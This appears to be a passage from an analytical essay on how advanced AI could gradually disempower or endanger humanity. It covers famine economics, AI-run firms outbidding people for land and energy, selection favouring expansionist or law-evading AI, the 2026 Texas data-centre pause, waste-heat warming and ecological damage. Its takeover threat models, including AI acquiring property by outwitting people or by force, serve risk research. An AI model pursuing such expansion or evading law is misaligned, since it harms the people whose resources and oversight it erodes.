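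A person's exchange entitlement can shrink even after a good harvest, for example if he loses his job or if food prices rise faster than his wages. Sen compares a farm labourer with a sharecropper, who works someone else's land for part of the crop. The two may be equally poor, but if a cyclone destroys some of the crop, the landlord may dismiss the labourer, who then has no income. The sharecropper gets less rice than usual, but he can still eat it. AI could put most people in the labourer's position at the same time.

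Sen's most famous case is the Bengal famine of 1943–44, which killed between 800,000 and 3.8 million people. Sen argued that Bengal had enough food for everybody, according to Ó Gráda's summary in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010). Wartime speculation turned a minor shortfall into a disastrous fall in the amount of rice reaching the market, and high prices hit labourers, among others. Officials had also seized and destroyed boats that an invading Japanese army might have used, which damaged the livelihoods of fishermen and boatmen.

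Historians still dispute how much food Bengal had in 1943. That February, a Bengal minister put the province's rice production at 6.9 million tons and its needs at 9.3 million, a shortfall of 26%. Ó Gráda calculates that even nine million tons, about a normal year's output, would have provided less than 2,000 calories a day for an adult man. When officials searched for large hoards, they found only 100,000 tons. Bowbrick (2020), in *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics*, goes much further, claiming that economists and statisticians have repeatedly refuted Sen's account. If the minister's figures were even roughly right, Bengal is poor evidence that people starve when there is plenty of food.

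The Bengal famine of 1943 is evidence about who gets fed. Up to a million workers in Calcutta produced more than half of India's war-related output, and the authorities forcibly requisitioned rice for the city's "priority classes". Poor people from the surrounding countryside came to the city to look for food. In London, the war cabinet decided that it couldn't divert ships to carry grain to India before the next harvest. Whatever the size of the harvest, the government looked after the people whose work it needed, much as Kulveit and colleagues would expect.

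Bengal has serious limits as a guide to an AI economy, though. It was poor and at war, and had little food to spare even on Sen's account, whereas an economy transformed by AI might be many times richer than today's. Famine spread there within months, while neglect could take years, which would leave more time to respond. Rice sellers in Bengal also had plenty of customers, because other people were buying the food that the poor couldn't afford. The famine therefore shows how losing income can lead to hunger, but not how suppliers can close for lack of demand.

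Sen attributed the absence of famine in rich countries to social security rather than to average wealth, since large numbers of people there were out of work for long periods. He thought that without social security, the unemployment of his day would have caused widespread starvation in Britain and America. Many people in those countries had therefore already lost the ability to live by their labour, but social security kept them fed. Sen also argued that famines are unlikely in democracies, because a free press and the threat of losing elections force governments to act. Disempowered people might still have social security, but they would have lost much of their power to defend it.

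### Where the route breaks

A shop can stay open whether its customers spend wages or benefits. The medicine network with 380,000 patients loses $3 million a year, so a subsidy of about $8 per patient a year would cover the loss. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out what it earns.

Transfers would be hardest to afford at the start. In the example of a sudden jump in automation, replacing the 0.90 that each worker lost would take about a third of output. If the economy then grew by 18% a year, the same payment would take about 6% of output ten years later. How much warning governments get depends on what is holding automation back. Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually if the constraint is a shortage of computing power, but that some workers' wages drop abruptly after a breakthrough if the constraint is a lack of good enough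 algorithms. In the second case, suppliers could close before the first payments arrive.

Governments could also slow automation or reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh show that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. But in their model, slowing automation to the pace that is best for wages eventually means giving up almost all the output the economy could have had.

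Many small markets would survive even without help. A bakery can stay in business with a few hundred regular customers, while a modern drug may need hundreds of thousands. Neglect would therefore probably end the supply of complicated goods long before it ended the supply of bread. A great many people could die for lack of a medicine, but extinction by this route would require the supply of simple necessities to fail everywhere too.

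Cheap AI labour would make small markets easier to serve. If it cut the medicine network's fixed costs to $6 million and its cost per patient to $20, the network could break even with about 33,000 patients instead of 400,000. Duvenaud himself expects almost every good and service to become cheaper at first. Restrepo's limit on wages is also reassuring in one way, because a worker paid at the limit earns just enough in an hour to rent the computing power that would do an hour of her most demanding work. Easier work needs less computing power, so an hour's wage would buy more than an hour of it. She could therefore always afford the labour for anything she could have done herself.

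People whom firms had abandoned could also work for one another. An unemployed baker and an unemployed plumber, for example, could still trade bread for repairs. Such people would produce far less than a modern economy does, perhaps too little to feed everyone now alive. But they would not all starve unless they had lost the necessary skills or could not get the land, fuel and materials they needed for the work.

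## Competition for land, energy and materials

Unemployed people would need land, fuel and building materials to support one another, but the supply of these can't grow as fast as the economy. AI-run firms need them too, and may be able to pay much more for them. People could then have more of almost everything else, including cheap medicine and plentiful entertainment, yet be unable to afford a place to live.

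Competition for land, energy and materials depends on opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use that somebody gives up. Suppose an acre of wheat brings a farmer $500 a year, and a firm offers $5,000 a year to put servers on it. Growing wheat there now has an opportunity cost of $5,000, although the seed and the tractor cost no more than before. A farmer who cares only about money will keep growing wheat only if bread buyers match the firm's offer. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic pressure to move resources away from people if AI systems can use those resources more efficiently. Better servers would raise the firm's offer for the land, and so the price of bread, even if AI had made the farm work and the baking almost free.

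### Getting richer on the way to ruin

Suppose a tenant spends 10% of her income today on the scarce inputs she needs to survive, and their price grows five percentage points a year faster than her income. After *t* years they cost 0.10 × *e*<sup>0.05*t*</sup> of her income, which reaches 100% when *t* = ln 10 / 0.05, or about 46 years. The table shows what happens if her income starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year while the cost of these inputs grows by 8%, both compounded continuously.

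| Year | Income | Cost of subsistence | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 10 | 135 | 22 | 113 |
| 20 | 182 | 50 | 133 |
| 30 | 246 | 110 | 136 |
| 40 | 332 | 245 | 87 |
| 46 | 397 | 396 | 1 |

The amount she has left to spend on other things grows for about 26 years, peaking at 53% above where it started. If those things were also getting cheaper, she would feel richer still. By year 40 she has slightly less to spend on them than at the start, and by year 46 she has nothing. She could have seen this coming from the share of her income that went on subsistence, which doubled every 14 years, much more easily than from her spending on clothes and travel.

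How long her income would cover subsistence depends on the gap between the two growth rates. With a gap of one percentage point a year, subsistence would take up all her income after 230 years, and with ten points it would do so after 23. Better farming and insulation could also close the gap. If they cut the land and energy she needed by 5% a year, her costs would stay at 10% of her income indefinitely.

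The tenant's rent goes to whoever owns her plot. Suppose her neighbour has the same income but owns the plot she lives on. In year 46 the neighbour still has 397 to spend, and if she also owns the tenant's plot, she has nearly 800. As long as people own the land, a rise in its price moves money from people without land to people with it. People as a whole can lose only if they no longer own the land.

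### Economic models with AI as a competitor

Economists usually call this kind of squeeze Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until people have barely enough to live on. Industrialisation let rich countries escape this. *The Economics of Transformative AI* attributes the escape partly to a shortage of workers, which raised wages because labour could not multiply the way factories and machines could. Living standards in advanced economies have since grown about twentyfold. If AI can do human work, labour can multiply too, and something else becomes the bottleneck.

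Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, analyse what happens when production is limited by land or another resource in fixed supply. As machine labour multiplies, real wages fall and the owners of the fixed resource receive the gains. Workers can lose even if factories need almost no land, because they still need somewhere to live. The rich might take the homes near a city's centre, leaving everyone else with longer journeys. But a government could tax income from land without reducing the amount of land, and use the money to compensate those who lose out.

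At the end of the chapter, Korinek and Stiglitz drop the assumption that people own the AI. They suppose that AI has surpassed human intelligence, that people don't or can't assert ownership over it, and that the market system otherwise survives. People and AI systems both need resources to maintain themselves and multiply. AI gets steadily better at producing things and at turning energy, silicon and aluminium into more AI. For the latter, Korinek and Stiglitz cite the broad version of Moore's law, in which a dollar buys twice as much computing power roughly every two years. A human body still needs about as much food as it ever did, so people lose the competition for resources in the long run unless somebody acts to prevent it.

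Most people might notice nothing wrong at first. AI would mainly bid up the prices of materials such as silicon, which people hardly want for themselves. Humanity as a whole would gain from trading with AI, although people without useful skills would already be losing income. Later the competition would spread to land and energy. The population would shrink, though not necessarily through starvation, since enough people might decide they couldn't afford to raise children the way they wanted.

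Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives the mathematical version. He treats humans and machines alike, as entities that use up resources and supply labour. The number of each kind in the next period is its present number multiplied by a growth factor, which depends on how much each member gets. His simplest economy has one good and one fixed resource, *T*, which could be land:

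*Y* = *T*<sup>α</sup>(*A*<sub>h</sub>*L*<sub>h</sub> + *A*<sub>m</sub>*L*<sub>m</sub>)<sup>1−α</sup>

Here *Y* is output, *L*<sub>h</sub> and *L*<sub>m</sub> are the numbers of humans and machines, *A*<sub>h</sub> and *A*<sub>m</sub> are their productivities, and α is the share of output that goes to landowners. Each human needs *s*<sub>h</sub> of the good for the population to hold steady, and each machine needs *s*<sub>m</sub>.

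Suppose people own all the land. Machines multiply until each one earns only its upkeep, and a person who can do the work of one machine earns the same amount. If α, land's share of output, is one third and machines become twice as productive for the same upkeep, the human wage halves, but output and the income from land both quadruple. After three such doublings, the wage is an eighth of what it was and the income from land is 64 times as large. Someone who lives on wages alone eventually starves, while someone who owns even a small plot becomes very rich.

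In Korinek's model, machines let the land support more people only if (1 − α) × *A*<sub>m</sub>/*s*<sub>m</sub> is greater than *A*<sub>h</sub>/*s*<sub>h</sub>, where *A*/*s* is the work done per unit of upkeep by a machine (m) or a person (h). With α at one third, a machine has to do more than one and a half times as much work as a person per unit of upkeep. Below that level, its upkeep takes more from people than its work provides, even if they own it.

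Korinek's main result is about survival in a more general economy with many goods. If machines keep becoming more productive, human wages and human numbers both fall to zero unless one of these conditions holds:

- AI has no property of its own, so people collect everything beyond the machines' upkeep.
- AI has no use for any of the fixed resources that go into what people consume.
- AI needs some good that nobody can produce without human labour.

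The last condition contradicts the premise that AI can replace human work. The middle one is implausible for land and energy, because servers need both. The remaining condition is ownership, but people shouldn't need to own everything. In the simple version, if they permanently kept a tenth of the land, their income from it would also quadruple each time machines became twice as productive, and they wouldn't die out. The danger is that their share keeps shrinking.

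Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, suggests how the human share of property might shrink. AI systems could accumulate property because they are more productive or more patient than people, or they could get it outside the market by outwitting people or using force. He also rejects the idea that an economy needs human customers, since machines could produce goods for other machines and such an economy could still grow.

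Korinek's present-day example of such an agent is the large technology company. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports his view that firms such as Google and Facebook absorb more and more resources to maintain and improve themselves, including $20 billion for server farms in 2018. The comparison is loose because people still own these companies, even if shareholders have little control over them.

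As a remedy, Korinek and Stiglitz propose a kind of human "reservation". People already own some of the land, and if the law stopped them from transferring it to AI, they could keep using it however expensive it became. Energy is harder to protect because people use it up, so they would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year, or an income that rose with its price. The ban on sales matters because people might be less patient than AI and tempted by its offers. A farmer who sold her land and invested the money in the machine economy could end up richer than one who kept the farm, but if she spent the money, she would leave her children with neither the farm nor the money. This assumes that AI systems respect the reservation, and whether property titles would last that long is a separate problem.

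### Duvenaud's acre

Duvenaud described a similar future on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He expects a comfortable period at first, when people have already lost much of their influence but nobody has a strong reason to take anything more from them. Eventually the machine economy doubles so many times that some basic resource runs short, and from then on people have to compete with machines for it. Duvenaud has no firm opinion on whether that resource will be land, power or something else.

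He imagines living with his family on an acre of land, or in a big luxury apartment, as part of a small commune that has accepted opting out of the economy. Then the government, or whoever runs the rest of the economy, starts to regard the commune as "criminally decadent", because perhaps ten or a hundred people are using a whole acre, with its energy and sunshine, to run their small brains for only their own benefit. The same resources could run millions of virtual beings that others find more sympathetic or consider morally superior, so keeping the acre comes to seem selfish.

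Energy could stay plentiful for centuries or only for decades, depending on how fast its use grows. Korinek and Stiglitz put human energy use at about 0.1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which would leave room for ten doublings. The true figure is closer to 0.01%, which leaves room for about thirteen. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would take roughly 465 years to equal all of that sunlight. At 18% a year, the growth rate that Korinek and Suh's simulations reach under full automation, it would take about 56 years, and waste heat would cause problems well before then.

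A family that owned the acre could refuse every offer, so they wouldn't lose it through high prices alone. The moral condemnation is therefore essential, because it gives a government a reason to tax or seize the land. Duvenaud points out that people already accept a mild form of this. Some defend property taxes because they push older people out of houses now too big for them and make room for young families. Such a tax could eventually ruin the neighbour in the earlier example, who owned the plot she lived on. If she paid a tenth of what the plot would rent for, the tax would start at 1% of her income and reach 100% after 92 years.

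Wiblin doubted that AI systems would compete with people for land. He expected that people would already be dead or have an agreement permanently guaranteeing them part of the Earth. He argued that half the Earth's surface would be a negligible part of the solar system's resources, and that AI systems could use the rest far more easily than people could. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, which supports his point about scale.

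Duvenaud asked who would make such an agreement. He compared people to a monkey living in a jungle beside a growing city. A single city government that wants to keep monkeys alive can protect the forest. But if the city grows piecemeal, somebody eventually lives next to the monkey's last trees, has more children, and wants to expand. That person gains a lot by clearing the trees, even if there is plenty of empty land elsewhere. Duvenaud concluded that only strong global coordination could produce a stable good outcome, though he finds that frightening too, because the world might coordinate on something terrible and be unable to escape it.

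The comparison leaves out property law. A local court can stop a rich family from extending its garden over a poor neighbour's fence, so no world government is needed. The neighbour in Duvenaud's comparison could expand only if such protections had already failed or had never covered the monkey. Wiblin suggested that future protections might even be stronger than today's, because rival powers could build an AI to enforce their agreements and all inspect it to make sure that it would. Duvenaud agreed that coordination would probably get easier, but he worries that people will lose their influence before that happens and that the machines will then coordinate without them.

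### Does selection favour systems that expand?

Duvenaud's story depends on a neighbour that wants more land. He told Wiblin that evolutionary pressure selects by default for "locust-like beings" that like growth for its own sake. Hendrycks (2023) makes the argument at length in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others, so it doesn't require genes.

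Hendrycks thinks AI will meet all three conditions. Systems will vary because users want different things, developers will base new systems on old ones, and some systems will be copied more than others. A company that tells its AI "don't get caught breaking the law" gives it more options than a company that tells it not to break the law, so the AI with the looser instruction will tend to do better, and competitors will copy it. Hendrycks calls the resulting behaviour selfish, meaning that it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. Millions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime, so the population of AI systems could change quickly.

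Applied to land, the argument implies that firms that keep acquiring more will displace firms that are content with what they have. But Lewontin's conditions don't determine how quickly this will happen. Suppose 1% of the economy belongs to firms that buy farmland whenever it is profitable, and the rest belongs to firms that leave farmland alone. If the buyers grow two percentage points a year faster, they will make up half of the economy in about 230 years, or in about 23 years if they grow 20 points faster. A law that made buying farmland unprofitable would remove their advantage.

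The traits that selection favours also depend on who does the selecting. Dogs became useful and mostly friendly because people chose which ones had puppies. While people decide which AI systems to buy and copy, systems spread by being useful to people, though Hendrycks warns that appearing useful may be enough. Once AI-run firms make most of those choices, a system can spread without being useful to people. Disempowerment would therefore change what selection favours, even if it made selection no stronger.

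Hendrycks mentions several things that could weaken the process. In a story that he considers far too optimistic, one careful laboratory sells its AI to everyone at a reasonable price, so AI systems vary little and selection has little effect. Global and economic coordination could limit competition, though it would have to go further than any so far. He also proposes designing AI systems' motivations carefully, restricting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. Some of these measures could fail if they covered only part of the world, because the systems outside them would continue to expand. Even then, an expanding firm would have to buy the family's acre or take it, and selection can't explain why the family would sell or why a court would let the firm take it.

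### Data centres and the Texas grid

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, already compete with other users for electricity. On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, told regulators to stop connecting new ones to the state's main grid until they had audited every project. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, and data centres made up about 90% of the requests, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). Data centres alone had therefore requested more than four times the state's record hourly demand, which was 91 gigawatts according to Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026).

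Grid connections are also scarce. ERCOT, the grid's operator, had been about to begin a study called Batch Zero to determine how much power each of the first group of projects could have, but postponed it after Abbott's letter. For the time being, the state was rationing access by administrative decision, and a company couldn't get connected simply by outbidding everyone else.

Earlier that summer Abbott had also directed regulators to make sure that data centres lowered residents' bills and paid for their own electrical infrastructure. Whether a data centre lowers bills depends partly on how much new infrastructure it needs and who pays for it. If a grid costs $100 million a year to run and households use a billion kilowatt-hours, grid costs add 10 cents to each kilowatt-hour. A data centre that doubles total use and needs another $50 million of equipment a year brings the average down to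 7.5 cents. If it needs another $200 million a year and everyone shares the bill, the average rises to 15 cents. Households also pay for the electricity itself, which may get more expensive if new power stations can't keep up with demand. Abbott's order is evidence that officials were worried about bills, but it doesn't show how much data centres had changed them.

Companies might also be able to avoid the pause by building in one of about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or by generating all their own power on site, as The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) explains. A company that installs its own gas turbines stays off the grid, but it still competes with other users for gas and pollutes the air nearby. New York had already imposed a one-year halt on similar projects in July, according to International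 Business Times UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*.

Some Texans doubted that the audit would achieve much. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that regulators had already asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 had replied. The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called the order "all hat and no cattle" and asked for enforceable laws. Cobler (2026) reports in *Data center audit lacks specifics even as Gov. Abbott, industry leaders tout it* that by mid-August the audit still lacked key details and policy watchers were questioning how far it would curb the industry's growth.

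This evidence is a weak guide to the long run. The 474 gigawatts are requests, and many of the projects may never be built. Texas can ease its shortage by building more power stations and lines, whereas the supply of land is fixed. People also own the companies involved, and their customers are mostly people and other human-owned firms. Most importantly, Texans still had influence when Abbott stopped the projects. His opponent in that year's election for governor was attacking him for having promoted the state to data-centre developers. Korinek and Stiglitz's models and Duvenaud's example of the acre describe what happens when a government no longer has that kind of reason to intervene.

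## Environmental damage from AI-run industry

AI-run industry could make places uninhabitable for people and keep operating, because machines tolerate conditions that people don't. A summer that kills crops and farm workers may add only a little to a factory's cooling bill. Even if nobody wanted a family's land, or the family refused every offer and won every case in court, it could still have to leave because nearby industry had made the land too hot to live on or poisoned the well. Critch's production-web story ends with companies using up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

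Factories have always polluted, but they have also needed workers, who breathe the same air and can strike or vote. An automated plant might have nobody on site, and its neighbours might have no say over whoever runs it.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. This includes energy from clean technology, so a fusion plant would warm its surroundings even though it would emit no carbon dioxide. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) estimates today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat has had little effect on the global climate so far.

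One extra watt per square metre over the whole Earth comes to about 510 terawatts. The world used just over 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, which is an average of about 19 terawatts. Energy use would have to grow about 27-fold to reach 510 terawatts. That would take 111 years at 3% a year, and nearly two centuries at 2025's growth rate of 1.7%.

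To turn heat into warming, Balbi and Lingam use the fact that the Earth must radiate as much energy as it absorbs, and that a hotter surface radiates more. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. If industry adds *Q* watts per square metre, the average temperature rises by:

Δ*T* = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1]

Here 288 is the present average temperature in kelvins, or about 15°C. One extra watt gives 0.3°C of warming, which people would survive. Balbi and Lingam take three more dangerous thresholds from other research. Rapid warming of about 6°C might make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At 12°C, large parts of the Earth could become too hot for people and most other mammals. At about 42°C, the planet could start to lose its water. The table shows how long energy use, starting from today's 19 terawatts, would take to cause each level of warming.

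| Warming | Extra heat (watts per square metre) | Energy use compared with today | Years at 3% growth | Years if use doubles every two years | Years if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3°C | 1 | 27 times | 111 | 9 | 5 |
| 6°C | 20 | 550 times | 213 | 18 | 9 |
| 12°C | 42 | 1,130 times | 238 | 20 | 10 |
| 42°C | 172 | 4,600 times | 286 | 24 | 12 |

The formula probably understates the warming, because it leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour. When Balbi and Lingam tested it on projected heat in the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36°C, while detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54°C. Climate scientists commonly expect a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps a little under 4 watts per square metre, to cause about 3°C of warming in the long run. If waste heat had the same effect, each watt per square metre would cause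 about 0.8°C, and 12°C of warming would need only 15 watts per square metre. Energy use would reach that level about one and a half doublings sooner than the formula implies, which is 35 years at 3% annual growth but only 18 months if energy use doubles every year. The timing therefore depends far more on the growth rate than on the exact sensitivity of the climate.

The oceans would delay the warming by decades, so people could underestimate how much was still to come. But waste heat stops when the machines do, unlike carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries. If enough people survived and regained control, they could therefore cool the planet by shutting down the machines.

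*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) extends the calculation until the Earth's surface reaches 100°C, which takes 333 years at 3% growth and 67 years at 15%. Its equations start from an Earth with no greenhouse effect, at about −18°C. Starting from the actual 15°C shortens these times to about 310 and 62 years.

The 15% growth rate is more questionable. Power demand from AI, which Nachtrieb and Smith put at 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, has recently grown at that rate, but the 67-year figure assumes that all energy use does so from the start. If only AI's demand grew at that rate, from roughly 50 gigawatts, its heat would take a little over 60 years just to reach one watt per square metre. UC San Diego reports a similar calculation by Tom Murphy, a physicist at the university, in which the Earth's surface boils after about 400 years. Murphy calls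 it neither realistic nor a prediction, and uses it to show that energy use can't keep growing indefinitely.

Solar power would heat the planet less than nuclear power, because panels add heat only by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on pale ground that reflects 30 of them. A panel that reflects 5 and turns 20 into electricity adds 25 units of heat. On dark ground that reflects 10, the same panel adds only 5. A nuclear plant would add about 60 units to supply the same electricity, since it turns only about a third of its heat into power.

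### How fast industry could grow

Waste heat is a distant problem at 3% annual growth, but an urgent one if industry doubles every year. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that industry could grow that fast. Binder starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much machinery a steelworks needs and how much steel goes into machinery. Binder then adds data on equipment and how fast it wears out, assumes that robots and computers replace all workers, and calculates the fastest rate at which such an economy could reproduce itself.

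An earlier post in his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, estimates the growth rate in steps. If labour were free, every factory ran around the clock and all output went into building more capacity, the economy would grow at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year. Paying for robots and computers lowers this to 0.79. More expensive minerals and energy lower it to 0.70, and construction delays lower it to 0.59, at which the economy doubles every 14 months. If people or machines consumed a plausible share of the output, the economy would double about every 26 months. Binder notes that other estimates assuming full automation, including one by Davidson and Hadshar (2025), are similar.

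These rates apply to an economy made up mostly of mines, machine shops and building sites, which today's economy would take several years to become. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. If all energy use followed that schedule and then doubled every one to two years, waste heat would reach one watt per square metre after roughly 9 to 12 years, and the 12°C level after 14 to 22.

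Binder holds technology constant, so his economy needs about twice the energy each time it doubles. Real economies have needed less. The Energy Institute reports that over the past 75 years the world economy grew 14-fold while energy demand grew six-fold. If that relationship continued, output would have to double about seven times, instead of five, to produce the first watt. Economists have long argued that better productivity and substitution can relax physical limits in this way. Malani tries to settle that dispute for waste heat in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*. Efficiency gains would delay the damage, but only by a few years if output doubled annually.

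A bigger doubt is whether anything like this growth will happen. The person who posted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Current production is mixed evidence. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that firms made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months from a tiny base. They also made 570,000 robotic arms, a much more established product, but that output was doubling only every eight years.

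### Carbon dioxide would probably come first

Fossil fuels supplied 86% of the world's energy in 2025, and energy use released about 36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If those emissions doubled every year for five years, they would total about 2,200 billion tonnes over that period, nearly as much as people have emitted since 1850. A machine economy that ran on coal would therefore change the climate through its emissions well before its waste heat became dangerous.

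Binder thinks that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, but that coal and gas could power growth for much longer. In his view, climate damage limits fossil fuel use more than supply does. But that limit only holds if someone chooses to avoid the damage, and his figures show why firms might not. Before accounting for construction delays, the economy he models grows at 0.79 a year on fossil fuels, or 0.58 if oil and gas production needs five times as much equipment, and at 0.45 on solar power with batteries. Even at the 0.58 rate, a country using fossil fuels would after five years have nearly twice the industry of one that started at the same size and used solar power. Cheaper panels would shrink this advantage. In 2025 renewables were the largest source of growth in the world's energy supply, and solar power made up 71% of the growth in renewables.

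### Oxygen, water and land

Running out of oxygen is the least likely of these dangers. Burning all the coal, oil and gas listed by Nachtrieb and Smith, enough for about a thousand years at the present rate of energy use, would consume only about 4% of the roughly 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen in the air. People in La Paz, at 3,600 metres, already live with about a third less oxygen in each breath than people on the coast. The carbon dioxide from burning that much fuel would devastate the climate long before anyone had trouble breathing. *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, an article by the biodiversity group EcoResilience Initiative, says the existing oxygen would last for hundreds of thousands of years even if plants and plankton stopped producing it.

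Fresh water is a more serious worry, though mainly a local one. Rain replaces surface water every year, and the Initiative reports that only 2% of river basins use 75% or more of their fresh water, though it concedes that farmers are pumping groundwater much faster than is sustainable. A factory can also ruin a town's supply by contaminating it. Removing salt from seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so supplying one person with 50 litres a day would take only about 64 kilowatt-hours a year. Growing that person's food could take a thousand cubic metres of water a year. Desalinating that much for everyone would use about 3 terawatts, roughly a sixth of the world's present energy supply. A rich machine economy could easily provide this, but people without income couldn't pay for it.

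If industry runs on solar power, land cover could become a problem before waste heat does. A square metre of panel in an average location yields about 40 watts averaged over day and night, so 510 terawatts would require about 13 million square kilometres, an area larger than Europe. Covering all the world's land would supply roughly 6,000 terawatts, still too little to warm the planet by 6°C on the formula above. In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100. People would have lost their farms by then, but because someone had taken their land rather than through environmental damage. Panels in an empty desert would displace no farms, but at that scale they could alter the weather elsewhere. Balbi and Lingam note that solar panels warm some regions and cool others, which makes the effect of very large installations hard to predict.

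### What people have done to other species

In the 1990s, farmers in India began giving their cattle a cheap painkiller called diclofenac. Cattle tolerated it, but vultures that ate the carcasses of treated animals died of kidney failure. Within about fifteen years, several species had declined by more than 95%. The farmers had nothing against vultures and didn't want anything that vultures had. India banned the veterinary use of the drug in 2006, and the vultures have survived so far.

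Habitat loss has threatened many more species than poisoning has. EcoResilience Initiative estimates that land-use change affects about 80% of species and climate change about 20%, and that farming now causes most habitat loss. It cites a typical projection that a million of the world's roughly 8.7 million species (11%) will eventually die out, but it expects a loss of 100,000 to 200,000 (1–2%).

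On either projection, most species survive human domination of the planet. This is only limited comfort to anyone who fears that AI would do to people what people have done to animals, because modern industry is only about 250 years old and its energy use has usually grown by a few per cent a year. A species can also survive in a much reduced state. Only a few thousand tigers remain in the wild, mostly where people have decided to leave room for them. A human population in that position would have avoided extinction but lost most of its future.

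The Initiative argues that even extreme ecological damage wouldn't kill everyone. It multiplies the handful of species needed for each natural service, such as pollination, by the number of habitat types, and concludes that 5,000 to 100,000 species would be enough, though it admits this estimate is rough. It also notes that the Netherlands is rich despite having only about 15% of its original biodiversity, and that land devastated by volcanoes or herbicides has tended to recover within 40 to 80 years. But the Netherlands imports food and animal feed, and devastated land recovers partly because seeds and animals arrive from healthy land nearby. Neither would be possible if the damage were worldwide.

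Unlike vultures, people can find out what is killing them and build shelters. A sealed, cooled building would protect its occupants from 12°C of warming, and the Initiative cites MELiSSA, a life-support project, as evidence that a closed habitat might need only about 25 species. Some people would probably survive in such places, so environmental damage would cause extinction only if every shelter eventually failed. Housing eight billion people and their crops would be far harder, and people without income or influence would depend on others to build the shelters and keep them powered.

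People, unlike vultures, also have legal claims. A family can sue a factory that poisons its well because the family can identify the factory. But if ten thousand plants on six continents each add a little heat, the family has no obvious defendant, even though it still owns its land, and stopping any one plant would barely change the temperature. Property law is therefore a weaker defence against this kind of pollution than against someone who wants to take the land.

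### What could prevent the damage

AI-run firms would have some reasons of their own to keep the planet cool, but these probably wouldn't be strong enough. A power station becomes less efficient as its surroundings warm up. If its steam is at 527°C, raising the outside temperature from 27°C to 39°C lowers its maximum efficiency from 62.5% to 61%. Warming that made whole regions uninhabitable for people would reduce the station's output by only about 2%. Storms and floods would cost firms more, but each firm would still keep all the profit from its own expansion while bearing only a small part of the damage it caused.

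Regulation could make firms pay for the rest. Binder doubts that governments could stop an industrial explosion altogether, since an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and some country would allow it for the profits. Heat and carbon dioxide add to the temptation, because that country would keep the profits but share the damage with everyone else. But a limit on heat would be less restrictive than a ban on robots, since firms could keep growing if they became more efficient or moved elsewhere. No country could hide an energy system many times larger than today's. Governments would also have plenty of time to agree on a limit if energy use grew by 3% a year, but if it doubled every year, heat might reach damaging levels before they could negotiate a treaty.

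Industry could also move into space. Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collection there "the obvious next step", and companies including SpaceX are already planning data centres in orbit. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit from such a move, but the physical argument is sound. Almost all of the Sun's energy misses the Earth, and heat released in orbit mostly radiates away into space. With no air or water to cool it, a one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need about a square kilometre of radiators. The energy would also have to be used in space, because beaming it down to the Earth would warm the planet further, as Balbi and Lingam point out. Firms would move early enough only if space became cheaper than the ground or if someone charged them for the heat they released on Earth.

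AI-run institutions might also protect the Earth because they valued it as a place for people to live. They could do this without giving people any power, just as a government can protect tigers without consulting them. A general instruction to obey environmental law might not be enough, because those laws cover the kinds of pollution people have faced so far. Many countries restrict how much warm water a power station may release into a river, but no international treaty limits the total heat that industry gives off. An AI system that followed every existing rule could still help to overheat the planet, unless people had set a limit on total heat while they still had the power to, or the system had some reason to propose one.

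## Cultural change and falling births

In the routes described so far, people want to go on living but lose something they need. Humanity could also die out with its needs met, if people stopped having enough children or if whoever was in charge came to believe that humans should make way for AI. Both depend on what people want, which culture largely shapes.

### Ideas that can outlive their believers

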